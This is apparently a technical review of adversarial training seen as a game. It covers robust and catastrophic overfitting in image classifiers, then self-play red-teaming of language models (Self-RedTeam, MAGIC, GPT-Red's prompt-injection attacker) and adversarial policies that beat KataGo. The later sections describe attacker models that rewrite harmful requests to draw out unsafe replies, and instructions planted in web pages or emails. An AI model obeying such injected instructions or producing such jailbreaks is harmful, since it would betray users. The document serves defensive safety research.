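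They describe training before the learning rate is cut as a balance between attacker and defender, which the cut upsets by strengthening the defender. Their explanation for the resulting loss of robustness uses the robust and non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose the attacker adds a faint cat pattern to a training photograph of a dog. At the high learning rate, the network keeps classifying the result as a cat. With the smaller steps after the cut, it can draw a more intricate boundary and learn that this particular image is a dog, but it also learns to associate the cat pattern with dogs. Test photographs of cats already contain such patterns, so the attacker can now make the network answer "dog" by strengthening them, which is easier than adding patterns from another class.

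To look for memorisation, Wang and colleagues saved perturbed training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later versions of the network on them. The later versions classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly without a cut, but most of them correctly after the cuts.

Four further checks examined whether this memorisation causes the fall.

- They planted non-robust patterns of varying strength in the training images and trained for ten more epochs. Stronger patterns reduced robust accuracy on test images, and the reduction was much larger when they also cut the learning rate.
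- They gave the perturbed test images that fooled the later network to the version from epoch 60. As overfitting progressed, the older version found less and less evidence in them of the class that the later network had predicted.
- If the network had often mistaken training images of class A for class B before the cut, its mistakes in the opposite direction on test images tended to increase afterwards. Without a cut there was almost no such correlation.
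- The table of errors by pair of classes became more symmetric after the cut.

The third check is the most persuasive, because few other explanations would predict that the errors reverse direction. The fourth follows largely from the third. The second is harder to interpret, since a perturbation made for one network often affects another less the more their weights differ.

Robust overfitting also depends on the attacker's strength. When Wang and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from zero to 20/255, robust overfitting grew worse up to about 10/255 and then lessened. They argue that a weak attacker adds few non-robust features to memorise, and a very strong one adds more than the network can fit. The explanation for very strong attackers doesn't require game theory, because a network that can't fit its training images has less opportunity to overfit them, whether or not an attacker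 made them difficult.

### Training for 500 epochs without the decline

If the learning-rate cut gives the defender too much of an advantage, weakening the defender or strengthening the attacker should help. Wang and colleagues tried both. Their method, ReBAT, keeps a running average of the network's past weights, penalises the current network when its predictions differ from those of the averaged network, and divides the learning rate by about 1.5 instead of 10. A second version also raises the attacker's budget after the cut. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the same small residual network, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The peak is the checkpoint that did best against PGD on held-out images.

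| Training | Clean accuracy, peak | Clean accuracy, end | Robust accuracy, peak | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 81.61% | 84.67% | 47.51% | 42.31% |
| Averaged weights, rate divided by 10 | 83.50% | 84.94% | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| Averaged weights, rate divided by 1.3 | 81.17% | 81.27% | 50.80% | 50.75% |
| ReBAT | 81.86% | 81.91% | 51.13% | 51.22% |

The third row shows that most of the improvement comes from cutting the learning rate less sharply. Combined with weight averaging, this smaller cut removes nearly all of the decline, and the penalty in ReBAT adds at most about half a point.

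Strengthening the attacker after the cut also reduced the decline in robust accuracy, but it lowered clean accuracy. With averaged weights and the usual cut, AutoAttack accuracy fell between peak and end by 6.1 points at a budget of 8/255, 3.3 at 12/255 and 1.1 at 16/255. Clean accuracy at the peak was 83.5%, 78.2% and 69.5%, respectively.

The longest run combined ReBAT with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes patches of one image into another. Final robust accuracy was 50.22% with 200 epochs of training and 51.32% with 500. With CutMix and averaged weights alone, the extra 300 epochs added only 0.11 points. So robust accuracy doesn't have to decline in a long run, at least when the learning rate stays fairly high.

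### Why this balance is not a Nash equilibrium

The level stretch at a learning rate of 0.1 can look like an equilibrium, since both players keep moving and neither gets ahead. But the effect of the cut shows that it wasn't one. Let F(w) be the worst-case loss of the weights w on the training images, and let δ be any worst-case perturbation for w. If training later finds weights v with a lower worst-case loss, then

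$$f(v,\delta)\;\le\;F(v)\;<\;F(w)\;=\;f(w,\delta).$$

The defender could therefore have gained by switching from w to v while the attacker's strategy stayed fixed, so w belongs to no pure Nash equilibrium. The loss under attack fell after the cut, which shows that training did find such a v. The argument assumes only that PGD comes close enough to the worst case for the measured drop to be real, and does not require linearity or convexity.

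The weights before the first learning-rate cut were also not optimal in the game played on new images with the error count as the payoff. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images rose just after that cut and then declined.

A Nash equilibrium depends on the payoff and the choices open to each player, not on the learning rate. The "balance" that Wang and colleagues describe is better described as a steady level of performance for two particular algorithms. At a high learning rate, large, noisy steps probably keep the defender from settling into solutions it could otherwise reach.

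Wang and colleagues also see a link with the linear theory, because the defender in the SLAR game falsely fits non-robust features as well. The resemblance is limited, because the defender in the linear game reverses the weight on a feature for every input. A full reversal would ruin clean accuracy, but clean accuracy rises during robust overfitting, by three points in the first row of the table. The network evidently keeps using most non-robust features in their normal direction and learns exceptions for individual training images. Consistent with this, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that test images that lose their robustness after the peak are still classified correctly without an attack.

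### When the attacker maximises the wrong loss

Robey and colleagues argue instead that robust overfitting arises because the attacker maximises cross-entropy, which can lead it away from perturbations that cause misclassification.

In their ten-class example, such an attacker prefers a perturbation that leaves the correct class barely ahead to one that causes an error. An attacker that maximises the margin loss, which is the log-probability of the best wrong class minus that of the correct class, makes the opposite choice. If the first perturbation gives the correct class and its closest rival probabilities of 0.11 and 0.10, the margin loss is −0.10. If the second gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the margin loss is higher, at +0.04.

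With K classes, a correct prediction gives the right class a probability of at least 1/K, so its cross-entropy is at most ln K. A wrong prediction gives it at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2. Any loss between these values is compatible with either outcome:

$$\ln 2\;\le\;\text{loss}\;\le\;\ln K .$$

The ambiguous range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and extends to 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With two classes, as in the SLAR game, both ends equal ln 2 and the range is a single point, where the classes tie, so results about that game cannot be used to detect this problem.

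With two classes, maximizing cross-entropy causes a misclassification whenever the attack budget allows one, but with three classes it can fail to do so even if the classifier is linear. Robey and colleagues give an example with scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁), an input at (0, −1) whose correct class is the first, and a Euclidean budget of 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest when the attacker adds (0, 0.8), which gives scores of (0.2, 0, 0) and a loss of 0.97, but the prediction is still correct. Adding (0.57, 0.57) gives a lower loss of 0.92, but the scores become (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and the prediction is wrong.

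Their remedy makes the game non-zero-sum by giving the attacker and defender different objectives. For each wrong class, an attack called BETA runs a separate gradient search for the perturbation that most increases that class's score relative to the correct one. It keeps the most successful perturbation, and the defender takes an ordinary cross-entropy step on the perturbed image. If every search found its true maximum, BETA would cause an error whenever one was possible. The defender can still use cross-entropy because, after rescaling by 1/ln 2, it is an upper bound on the error count, so reducing it limits the errors.

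Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with several methods and tested each model with five attacks. The table shows each model's lowest accuracy across the five attacks, which its robust accuracy can't exceed.

| Training method | Lowest score at the peak | Lowest score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 44.32% | 44.12% |
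| BETA, 20 steps | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Training with BETA removed the decline and barely changed the peak. With ten steps, clean accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 83.7% for PGD.

The experiment doesn't establish that the wrong loss caused the decline, because BETA changes the strength of the attack as well as its objective. On CIFAR-10, it runs nine searches per image, while PGD runs one. Wang and colleagues found that stronger attacks reduce robust overfitting, and they removed the decline with an attacker that still maximised cross-entropy.

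The test results raise another difficulty for the explanation. If the decline came from errors that cross-entropy attacks miss, one might expect such errors to be common in the overfitted network. When the PGD-trained network was at its peak, ten-step BETA did find more errors than ten-step PGD, reducing accuracy to 43.64% compared with 46.74%. By the end of training, accuracy was almost the same under both attacks, at 40.21% for BETA and 39.90% for PGD. These figures are for test images, and the mismatch could still matter on the training images. A cleaner test would use only two classes, where robust overfitting should disappear if the explanation of Robey and colleagues is right.

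The evidence for BETA is stronger when it is used to measure robustness. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, its estimates were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster.

### Attacks that give away the answer

The attacks above take many gradient steps. To save computation, researchers often train against a single-step attack, usually a variant of the fast gradient sign method. This training can fail through catastrophic overfitting, which, unlike robust overfitting, is sudden and leaves almost no robustness. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a fall in robust accuracy against ten-step PGD from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Finer measurements showed that the collapse took about 75 batches.

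In experiments by Robey and colleagues, a network trained on single-step attacks ended with 94.22% accuracy on test images altered by that attack but 1.49% under ten-step PGD. Its accuracy on clean test images was 75.43%, so the single-step attack was making images easier for it to classify.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that attacked ImageNet images could become easier to classify than clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. The attacker uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to infer the label from the change. The effect vanished when the attack took repeated steps or didn't use the true label. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without true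 labels. It also reports that moving in the attack direction could lower the loss over a range of step sizes.

A curved loss makes this possible. Suppose that using a fraction t of the budget, in the direction of the attack, gives some image the margin

$$m(t)=1-5t+6t^2 .$$

At t = 0 the margin is 1 and falling, so the single-step attack follows the gradient in this direction to t = 1. The margin there is 2, which makes the prediction safer than before. An attack with several smaller steps can find the point t = 0.42, where the margin is slightly negative and the classifier makes an error.

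A two-class linear classifier can't score higher under attack than on clean images, because the attack lowers every margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. If a deep network does, it is a sign that the linear approximation has failed within the attack budget.

Still, label leaking resembles the sign flip in the SLAR game, where the defender learns to read the label from the reversed feature. In both cases the perturbation depends on the label, and the defender exploits that dependence without becoming robust. In the linear game, the attacker then computes an exact best response to the new weights, which removes the defender's advantage, and play cycles. With a single-step attack on a deep network, however, each new perturbation can keep leaking the label, so training can settle into a state with almost no robustness instead of cycling. Catastrophic overfitting is thus poor evidence that the non-convergence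 theorem of Balcan and colleagues extends to deep networks, because the theorem assumes an attacker who always finds the best response, and the single-step attacker has stopped doing so.

Pan found that the training loss barely reflects this collapse. He saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of past weights. Over the 100 batches in which the collapse occurred, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine between the directions of the single-step and ten-step attacks fell from 0.82 to 0. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness. A flat training loss is therefore weak evidence that the players are near an equilibrium, because the loss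 depends on the attack used to compute it.

When robust accuracy on held-out images drops, Pan resets the weights to their average. This prevented every collapse in a training method that otherwise collapsed in half of its runs, and gave 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. The reset did not prevent collapse in plain single-step training, where the average eventually drifts too. Averaging would also fail to find the equilibrium of the one-feature SLAR game, where the weight alternates between −1 and 3. The average of those values is 1, but the equilibrium is at 0.

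Other explanations focus on what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the perturbation as a trigger like those in backdoor attacks, where a planted pattern controls the prediction. This fits label leaking well. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that networks forget features shared by several classes, gradually in robust overfitting and almost completely in catastrophic overfitting. It infers this from how strongly different classes rely on the same features, so the forgetting could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

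### Conflicts between training images

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AT-Field*, look for cycles in a different game, in which the players are the training images and each image's objective is to minimise the loss of its own batch. Images in the same batch share a loss, so they play a potential game, in which one function tracks every player's gains and gradient descent can find a local equilibrium. Xu and colleagues argue that images in different batches can conflict directly if they have different labels but the network represents them similarly. An update for one batch then undoes the update for the other, and training goes in cycles. Attacks make such pairs more common by pushing images towards other classes.

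AT-Field searches for the clean image whose representation is most similar to each perturbed image and adds its loss to the same batch with a weight of 0.1. It builds on TDAT, an existing single-step method, and was used to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. FGSM-PGI, another single-step method, had the highest AutoAttack score among the nine baselines.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
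|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGI | 81.71% | 54.38% | 48.60% |
| TDAT | 82.25% | 55.90% | 48.33% |
| AT-Field | 83.07% | 56.73% | 48.58% |

AT-Field improves on TDAT by 0.83 points under PGD but by only 0.25 under AutoAttack, and it doesn't beat the best baseline. On CIFAR-100 its AutoAttack accuracy is 26.51%, slightly below TDAT's 26.61%. Differences this small could be chance, since Pan reports a spread of 0.20 points between four runs of his own method. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) also lists two other single-step methods with higher scores, 49.99% and 50.10%, in a separate benchmark.

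AT-Field may gain clean accuracy simply because it adds clean images to the training loss. Raising their weight from 0.1 to 0.5 increased clean accuracy to 87.84% and cut AutoAttack accuracy to 40.54%. Matching each perturbed image with a random clean image, or with the least similar one, lowered performance to the level of the baselines, so similarity does seem to matter. But the most similar clean images may simply be useful training examples. The algorithm doesn't require the matched image to have a different label, so many of the pairs may not meet the paper's conditions for a conflict.

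The theory rests on a linear approximation that doesn't support its conclusion. Xu and colleagues reason that for small changes in the weights, the loss of each batch is nearly linear and therefore monotonic, so that two batches must either agree or conflict. With a single weight that would be right. With many weights, a small step d changes the losses of batches a and b by about

$$g_a^\top d\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_b^\top d,$$

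where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are their gradients. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the step (−1, −1) lowers both losses, while (−1, 1) lowers one and raises the other. The batches neither agree nor conflict in general. Complete conflict requires gradients that point in exactly opposite directions.

With ten classes, even two images with identical representations and different labels need not conflict completely. The network can raise the probabilities of both labels from 0.1 to 0.4 by lowering those of the other eight, which reduces the loss on both images.

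A conflict of this kind also doesn't imply a lasting cycle. Suppose there are only two classes, the network gives the first label a probability p for both images, and training alternates between batches containing one image or the other. Let s = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the score. A gradient step of size η raises s by η(1 − p) for the first image and lowers it by ηp for the second. With η = 0.1, the score settles into moving between about −0.025 and 0.025, so p stays within one percentage point of 50%. Halving the learning rate roughly halves the movement, which is the ordinary noise of training on batches, around the minimum of the summed loss. In the xy game, by contrast, smaller steps don't stop the outward spiral. Xu and colleagues don't measure whether the updates in their networks cycle.

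### Game dynamics, finite data and weak attacks

Each proposed cause of robust overfitting comes with a remedy that works, but the remedies change several things at once.

| Change to training | Effect | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A gentler cut in the learning rate | Little or no decline | The network memorises less of its finite training set |
| A larger attack budget after the cut | Smaller decline | The training images become harder to memorise |
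| BETA in place of PGD | Little or no decline | The attacker makes nine attempts per image instead of one |
| More training images | Higher peak and no steady decline | The defender fits each perturbed image less closely |

Finite data must be part of the explanation, because robust overfitting is a growing gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, and no such gap can exist if the players know the true distribution. But finite data isn't enough to cause a decline in robust test accuracy, since Wang and colleagues trained on the same 50,000 images for 1,000 epochs at a constant learning rate without one. Cutting the learning rate doesn't always cause a large decline either. When they trained MobileNetV2, a compact network, with standard PGD training, its AutoAttack accuracy fell by only 0.7 points from its peak to the end of training, compared with 5.2 for the residual network.

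The causes may therefore work together. A standard run combines a fixed dataset, a large cut in the learning rate and an imperfect attacker, and researchers have greatly reduced the decline by changing any one of them. If all three contribute, the success of one change doesn't show that it removed the main cause. The weak attack has a clearer role in catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists the single-step attack but fails against attacks with more steps. Even there, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that one single-step recipe collapsed on only one of three random seeds, so a weak attack can lead to collapse but doesn't always do so.

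Separating the causes would take experiments that vary them independently. An experiment could use two classes, so that the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy also maximises the error count, and newly generated images at every step, so that the network has no fixed training set to memorise. If robust accuracy on new images still fell after a cut in the learning rate, the remaining possible causes would be the dynamics of the game and PGD's failure to find the worst perturbation. A much stronger attack during training could help to tell those two apart.

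## Self-play training of language models and Go programs

Developers now also train large language models, the networks behind chatbots, by having an attacker model write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers while another model learns to resist them. Some papers on this training directly cite equilibrium theorems as a reason to expect a safe model. Developers have used self-play to train Go programs for longer, and researchers have tested more thoroughly how far those programs are from an equilibrium.

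### A safety theorem for language models

In Self-RedTeam, a method first released in 2025, one language model plays both attacker and defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues justify the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026) with a theorem about a zero-sum game. The attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and a judge model scores the exchange. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1, with 0 for a bare refusal. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. According to the theorem, a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every possible prompt.

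The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the defender at equilibrium gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.

1. The attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the average score down to −1. Since it can't gain by deviating, the average score at equilibrium must already be −1.
2. The defender could refuse everything and raise the average to at least 0. It can therefore gain by deviating, so this was not an equilibrium.

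The argument doesn't depend on the structure of the network, so it covers deep networks as well as linear models. It requires a judge that scores every reply correctly, a safe reply to every prompt, an attacker that can send any prompt, and training that reaches an equilibrium.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about safe replies. If a defender in a zero-sum game has a strategy that never scores below 0, its average score at equilibrium can't be below 0, because it could switch to that strategy. An image classifier has no such strategy, because it can't decline to answer and even the most robust networks misclassify many images under attack.

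A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem. If no reply to some request scores above 0, an attacker who always sends that request and a defender who always refuses are at a Nash equilibrium, but the model is useless. Liu and colleagues therefore include harmless requests in training and penalise the defender for refusing them. The defender gains h if its reply is harmless and loses h if it is harmful. It also gains r if it was right to refuse or comply and loses r if it was wrong. A harmless reply then scores h ± r and a harmful one −h ± r, so harmless replies always score above 0 and harmful ones below 0 only if h is larger than r. With h = r, a harmful reply to a prompt that the judge considers harmless would score 0, which counts as safe in the theorem.

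Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Training also includes rewards outside the zero-sum game, such as one for an attacker that preserves the intent of the request it rewrites. They treat these rewards as constraints on the players and state that the theorem still applies verbatim, but the proof needs a small repair. It uses a defender that refuses every request, and one of the constraints forbids refusing harmless ones. A defender that refuses harmful requests and answers the rest safely can take its place. The guarantee then covers only attackers that satisfy the constraints.

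### Results of Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrote half of the harmful requests to make them harder to recognise, and half of the harmless ones to make them look suspicious. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring outputs more likely in both roles.

For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, self-play reduced the success rate of harmful prompts from one adversarial benchmark from 74.2% to 37.2%, while training the defender on fixed attacks reduced it only to 50.5%. An automated attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation still succeeded in 66% of cases after self-play, down from 76%. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks under self-play.

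During training, the defender's share of harmless replies levelled off near 100%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training approaches the theorem's safe region. But a defender trained only on fixed attacks also reached nearly 100% and then did worse on new ones, so success against the training opponent is weak evidence of an equilibrium.

The benchmark results are evidence that the trained players are not at an equilibrium. If the attacker almost always fails, it would do better by switching to any prompt that draws out a harmful reply, and more than a third of the prompts in the adversarial benchmark did so. This argument assumes that the attacker is allowed to send such prompts and that the training judge would also call the replies harmful.

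### Subgame-perfect equilibrium

The theorem has a gap when the defender's replies are random, as language models' replies usually are. Suppose the best possible reply to prompt A is a refusal, which scores 0. The attacker always sends A and the defender always refuses. If the attacker sent prompt B instead, the defender would give an excellent answer (+1) half the time and a harmful one (−1) otherwise. These replies average 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to B, and the defender can't raise its score by improving its reply to a prompt it never receives. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet the model is unsafe on B half the time.

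Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, close the gap with a stricter concept. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender must play a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker currently never sends:

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid a)\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\pi}\big[r_D(a,d)\big]\quad\text{for every prompt } a,$$

where d is the reply, $r_D$ the defender's reward and $\pi_D^*$ its strategy. In the example, the defender would have to give the excellent answer to B every time. The safety proof is short. A best response gives positive probability only to the highest-scoring replies. If a refusal scores at least 0, the highest-scoring replies do too, so every reply the model might give is safe.

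This proof uses only the defender's half of the definition. The theorem therefore shows only that a model is safe if it always gives the highest-scoring reply, the judge is right, and a safe reply exists. It doesn't explain why training against an attacker would produce such a model, since training can sample only a tiny fraction of all prompts.

The concept also doesn't transfer easily to perturbed images. In the earlier triangle example, a midpoint could have come from either of two classes. The best label depends on how often the attacker moves each class there, so the classifier has no best response to the image alone. MAGIC may have a milder version of this problem, because its refusal reward depends on whether the original request was harmful, but the defender receives only the attacker's rewritten version.

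### Does MAGIC reach an equilibrium?

Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium intractable and approximate it by updating the defender for several steps with the attacker fixed, then updating the attacker with the defender fixed. Unlike Self-RedTeam, MAGIC uses separate networks for the two players. In a shared network, an update that helps the attacker also changes the defender, so neither player can deviate alone.

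MAGIC's attacker first learns from worked examples of rewritten requests, because ordinary chat models often refuse to write attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains the attacker in advance to keep the defender from dominating the game.

Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC and Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
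|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed adversarial prompts, WildGuardTest | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Fixed adversarial prompts, WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| Automated search, GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| Automated search, AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| Conversations over several turns, X-Teaming | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

MAGIC did better than Self-RedTeam against every attack, but the strongest adaptive attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

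The game also wasn't necessary for a low attack success rate. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded only 12.7% of the time against a model trained on plain harmful requests without an attacker, compared with 19.8% against MAGIC. The main benefit of the game in this comparison was fewer needless refusals. MAGIC complied with 96.8% of harmless requests that were worded suspiciously, while the model trained without an attacker complied with just 49.6%.

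Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, using 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved at first, but then their progress slowed, which the researchers interpret as the game reaching an equilibrium. The result shows only that one attacker stopped improving under one training method. AutoDAN-Turbo's 54.7% success rate indicates that much better attacks were available.

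Some of the same researchers were less favourable in November 2026. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers in this kind of training settle on a few strategies and defenders forget earlier attacks, which leads to a "shallow equilibrium" that hides remaining weaknesses. DACE rewards the attacker for covering a grid of 120 strategies and regularly tests the defender on attacks that succeeded before.

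Forgetting could produce cycles like those in the SLAR game, but Yu and colleagues' formal definition may miss it. They compare an attack's current success rate with the rate when the attack first worked. If the rate falls from 90% to 10% during training and later returns to 80%, the defender has forgotten most of what it learned, but by this measure it has improved by 10 points.

An older method, from *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), explicitly targets equilibrium. It keeps a population of attackers and defenders and computes an approximate equilibrium mixture of them to reduce exploitability, the amount by which a best-responding opponent can beat the value of the game. But a mixture that is unexploitable within its population can still lose to an attacker outside it.

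### Self-play at the scale of a commercial model

The largest published experiment of this kind is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker together with several defenders, using about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacks are mainly prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker can test an attack on the defender and revise it before submitting a final version. It is rewarded for a valid attack that succeeds, while the defender must both resist the attack and complete the user's task. These rewards usually don't sum to zero, so the theorem of Liu and colleagues doesn't directly apply.

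In smaller controlled runs, Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test and refine its attacks, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The defender's robustness to held-out attacks rose fastest and ended highest when it trained against the third attacker. That attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped during training as the defender learned to resist one strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another.

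An attacker trained against a single defender often learned only a narrow set of strategies, while one trained against several had to look for weaknesses in each. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, the attacks it found for one model didn't always work on the other eight.

Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking any given defender. This is evidence against a simple cycle, in which old attacks would keep returning. But because better attacks on the same defender existed, the earlier attackers weren't playing best responses, and the players had not yet reached an equilibrium. The steady improvement doesn't show whether they were getting close to one. Wallace and colleagues report no measure of exploitability or of the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating.

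OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues held out the strongest half of the attacks for testing, along with some datasets and the whole coding-agent domain. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these held-out tests. It also resisted every attack in a human-written set, after a correction for one grading error. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks against GPT-5.6 in a similar setting, fewer than 4% succeeded.

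GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during that last test, but it had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. The 4% therefore doesn't measure how well an attacker would do after further training against GPT-5.6. Researchers have run that kind of test on Go programs, and it changed the results greatly.

### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learns by playing against itself. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. One example is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of its opponent's past strategies. If players swap colours between games, an equilibrium strategy wins at least half its games on average against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win.

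In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained an adversary only to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see the weights. Using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, which makes KataGo far stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

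The adversary isn't a strong Go player, since human amateurs beat it, but its wins give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If each player has each colour half the time, no opponent can expect to win more than 50% of games against an equilibrium strategy. The adversary's win rate against KataGo was 97.3%, over 47 points higher.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games in one test against the updated program. After more training against the updated networks, the adversary won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the same strategy. A player that loses to amateurs should win very few games against perfect play, so this result suggests that the updated program had not reached an equilibrium, although a win rate below 50% doesn't by itself rule one out.

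In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: continued training on ring positions, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. New adversaries beat all three. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' results for 2022 and May 2023.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
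|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence most closely resembles adversarial training. In each round, the program trained partly against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising, and the adversary then trained against the new program. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions, trained with less than 5% of the program's training computation, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the program searched 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder.

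Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions. They suggest methods that train against a population of strategies, or DeepNash, which approximates a Nash equilibrium and has worked for the board game Stratego. They do not test either suggestion on KataGo.

### Differences from small perturbations

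The games differ in several ways that affect what their results can say about image classifiers.

| | Perturbed images | Prompts to a language model | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | A small change to a given input | Most or part of the text | Its own legal moves |
| What decides the outcome | The label in the dataset | A judge model or an automatic check | The rules |
| Safe strategy for the defender | None known | Refusal, if usefulness doesn't matter | Perfect play, which nobody can compute |
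| Conflict with ordinary performance | Yes, with current methods | Yes, through needless refusals | None in principle |

Go is the cleanest test of convergence because a robust equilibrium certainly exists. The game is finite and both players see the whole board, so it has a pure equilibrium, and a player who follows it never loses from a winning position. Yet neither self-play nor nine rounds of attack and defence reached this equilibrium. The SLAR game also has a robust equilibrium that its training procedure can miss.

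The mechanism seems to differ, though. In the SLAR game, adapting to a new attack makes the defender vulnerable to the previous one again. The Go programs kept beating old adversaries but lost to new variants of the same strategy. Their failure is more like the gap in robustness between training and test images in robust overfitting.

The attacker's problem is easier for image classifiers. Each attack starts from a given image and can change it only slightly, so standard methods can search the possible changes fairly thoroughly. Stronger attacks developed later lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by less than two percentage points. KataGo, by contrast, went from winning every game in one test to losing almost half after the adversary was retrained.

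The failures in Go are therefore not a reason to expect a similar collapse in classifiers trained with PGD, as long as the attacker keeps to the same budget. They are closer to what happens when a classifier faces a kind of change its training never included, or when one trained on single-step attacks faces attacks with more steps.

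## Measurements that could show whether a deep network is at an equilibrium

Robust accuracy, training loss and win rates give only indirect evidence of how close two players are to an equilibrium. The Nash gap, a measure from game theory, is direct. Researchers have estimated it for image generators, but apparently not for adversarially trained classifiers.

### The Nash gap

For a classifier w and a perturbation rule δ, the Nash gap adds up what each player could gain by deviating alone:

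$$\underbrace{\max_{\delta'} f(w,\delta')-f(w,\delta)}_{\text{attacker's possible gain}}\;+\;\underbrace{f(w,\delta)-\min_{w'} f(w',\delta)}_{\text{classifier's possible gain}} .$$

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use this quantity to measure convergence and count a pair as an approximate equilibrium if the gap is below a chosen tolerance.

In the one-feature SLAR game, suppose the defender plays w = 1 and the attacker responds with the full attack. The payoff is 1.015. The attacker can't raise it, but the defender could lower it to 0.995 by switching to w = −1, so the gap is 0.02. At the equilibrium, where w = 0 and the attacker shifts the feature's average to zero, the gap is zero. But if the attacker leaves the data unperturbed, the defender could gain 0.005 by switching from w = 0 to w = 1, so the gap depends on the attacker's choice as well as the classifier.

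The current payoff f(w, δ) cancels out of the sum, so the gap equals the worst-case loss of w minus the lowest loss that any classifier can reach on the perturbed data. Since cross-entropy and the error count are never negative, the gap can't exceed the worst-case loss.

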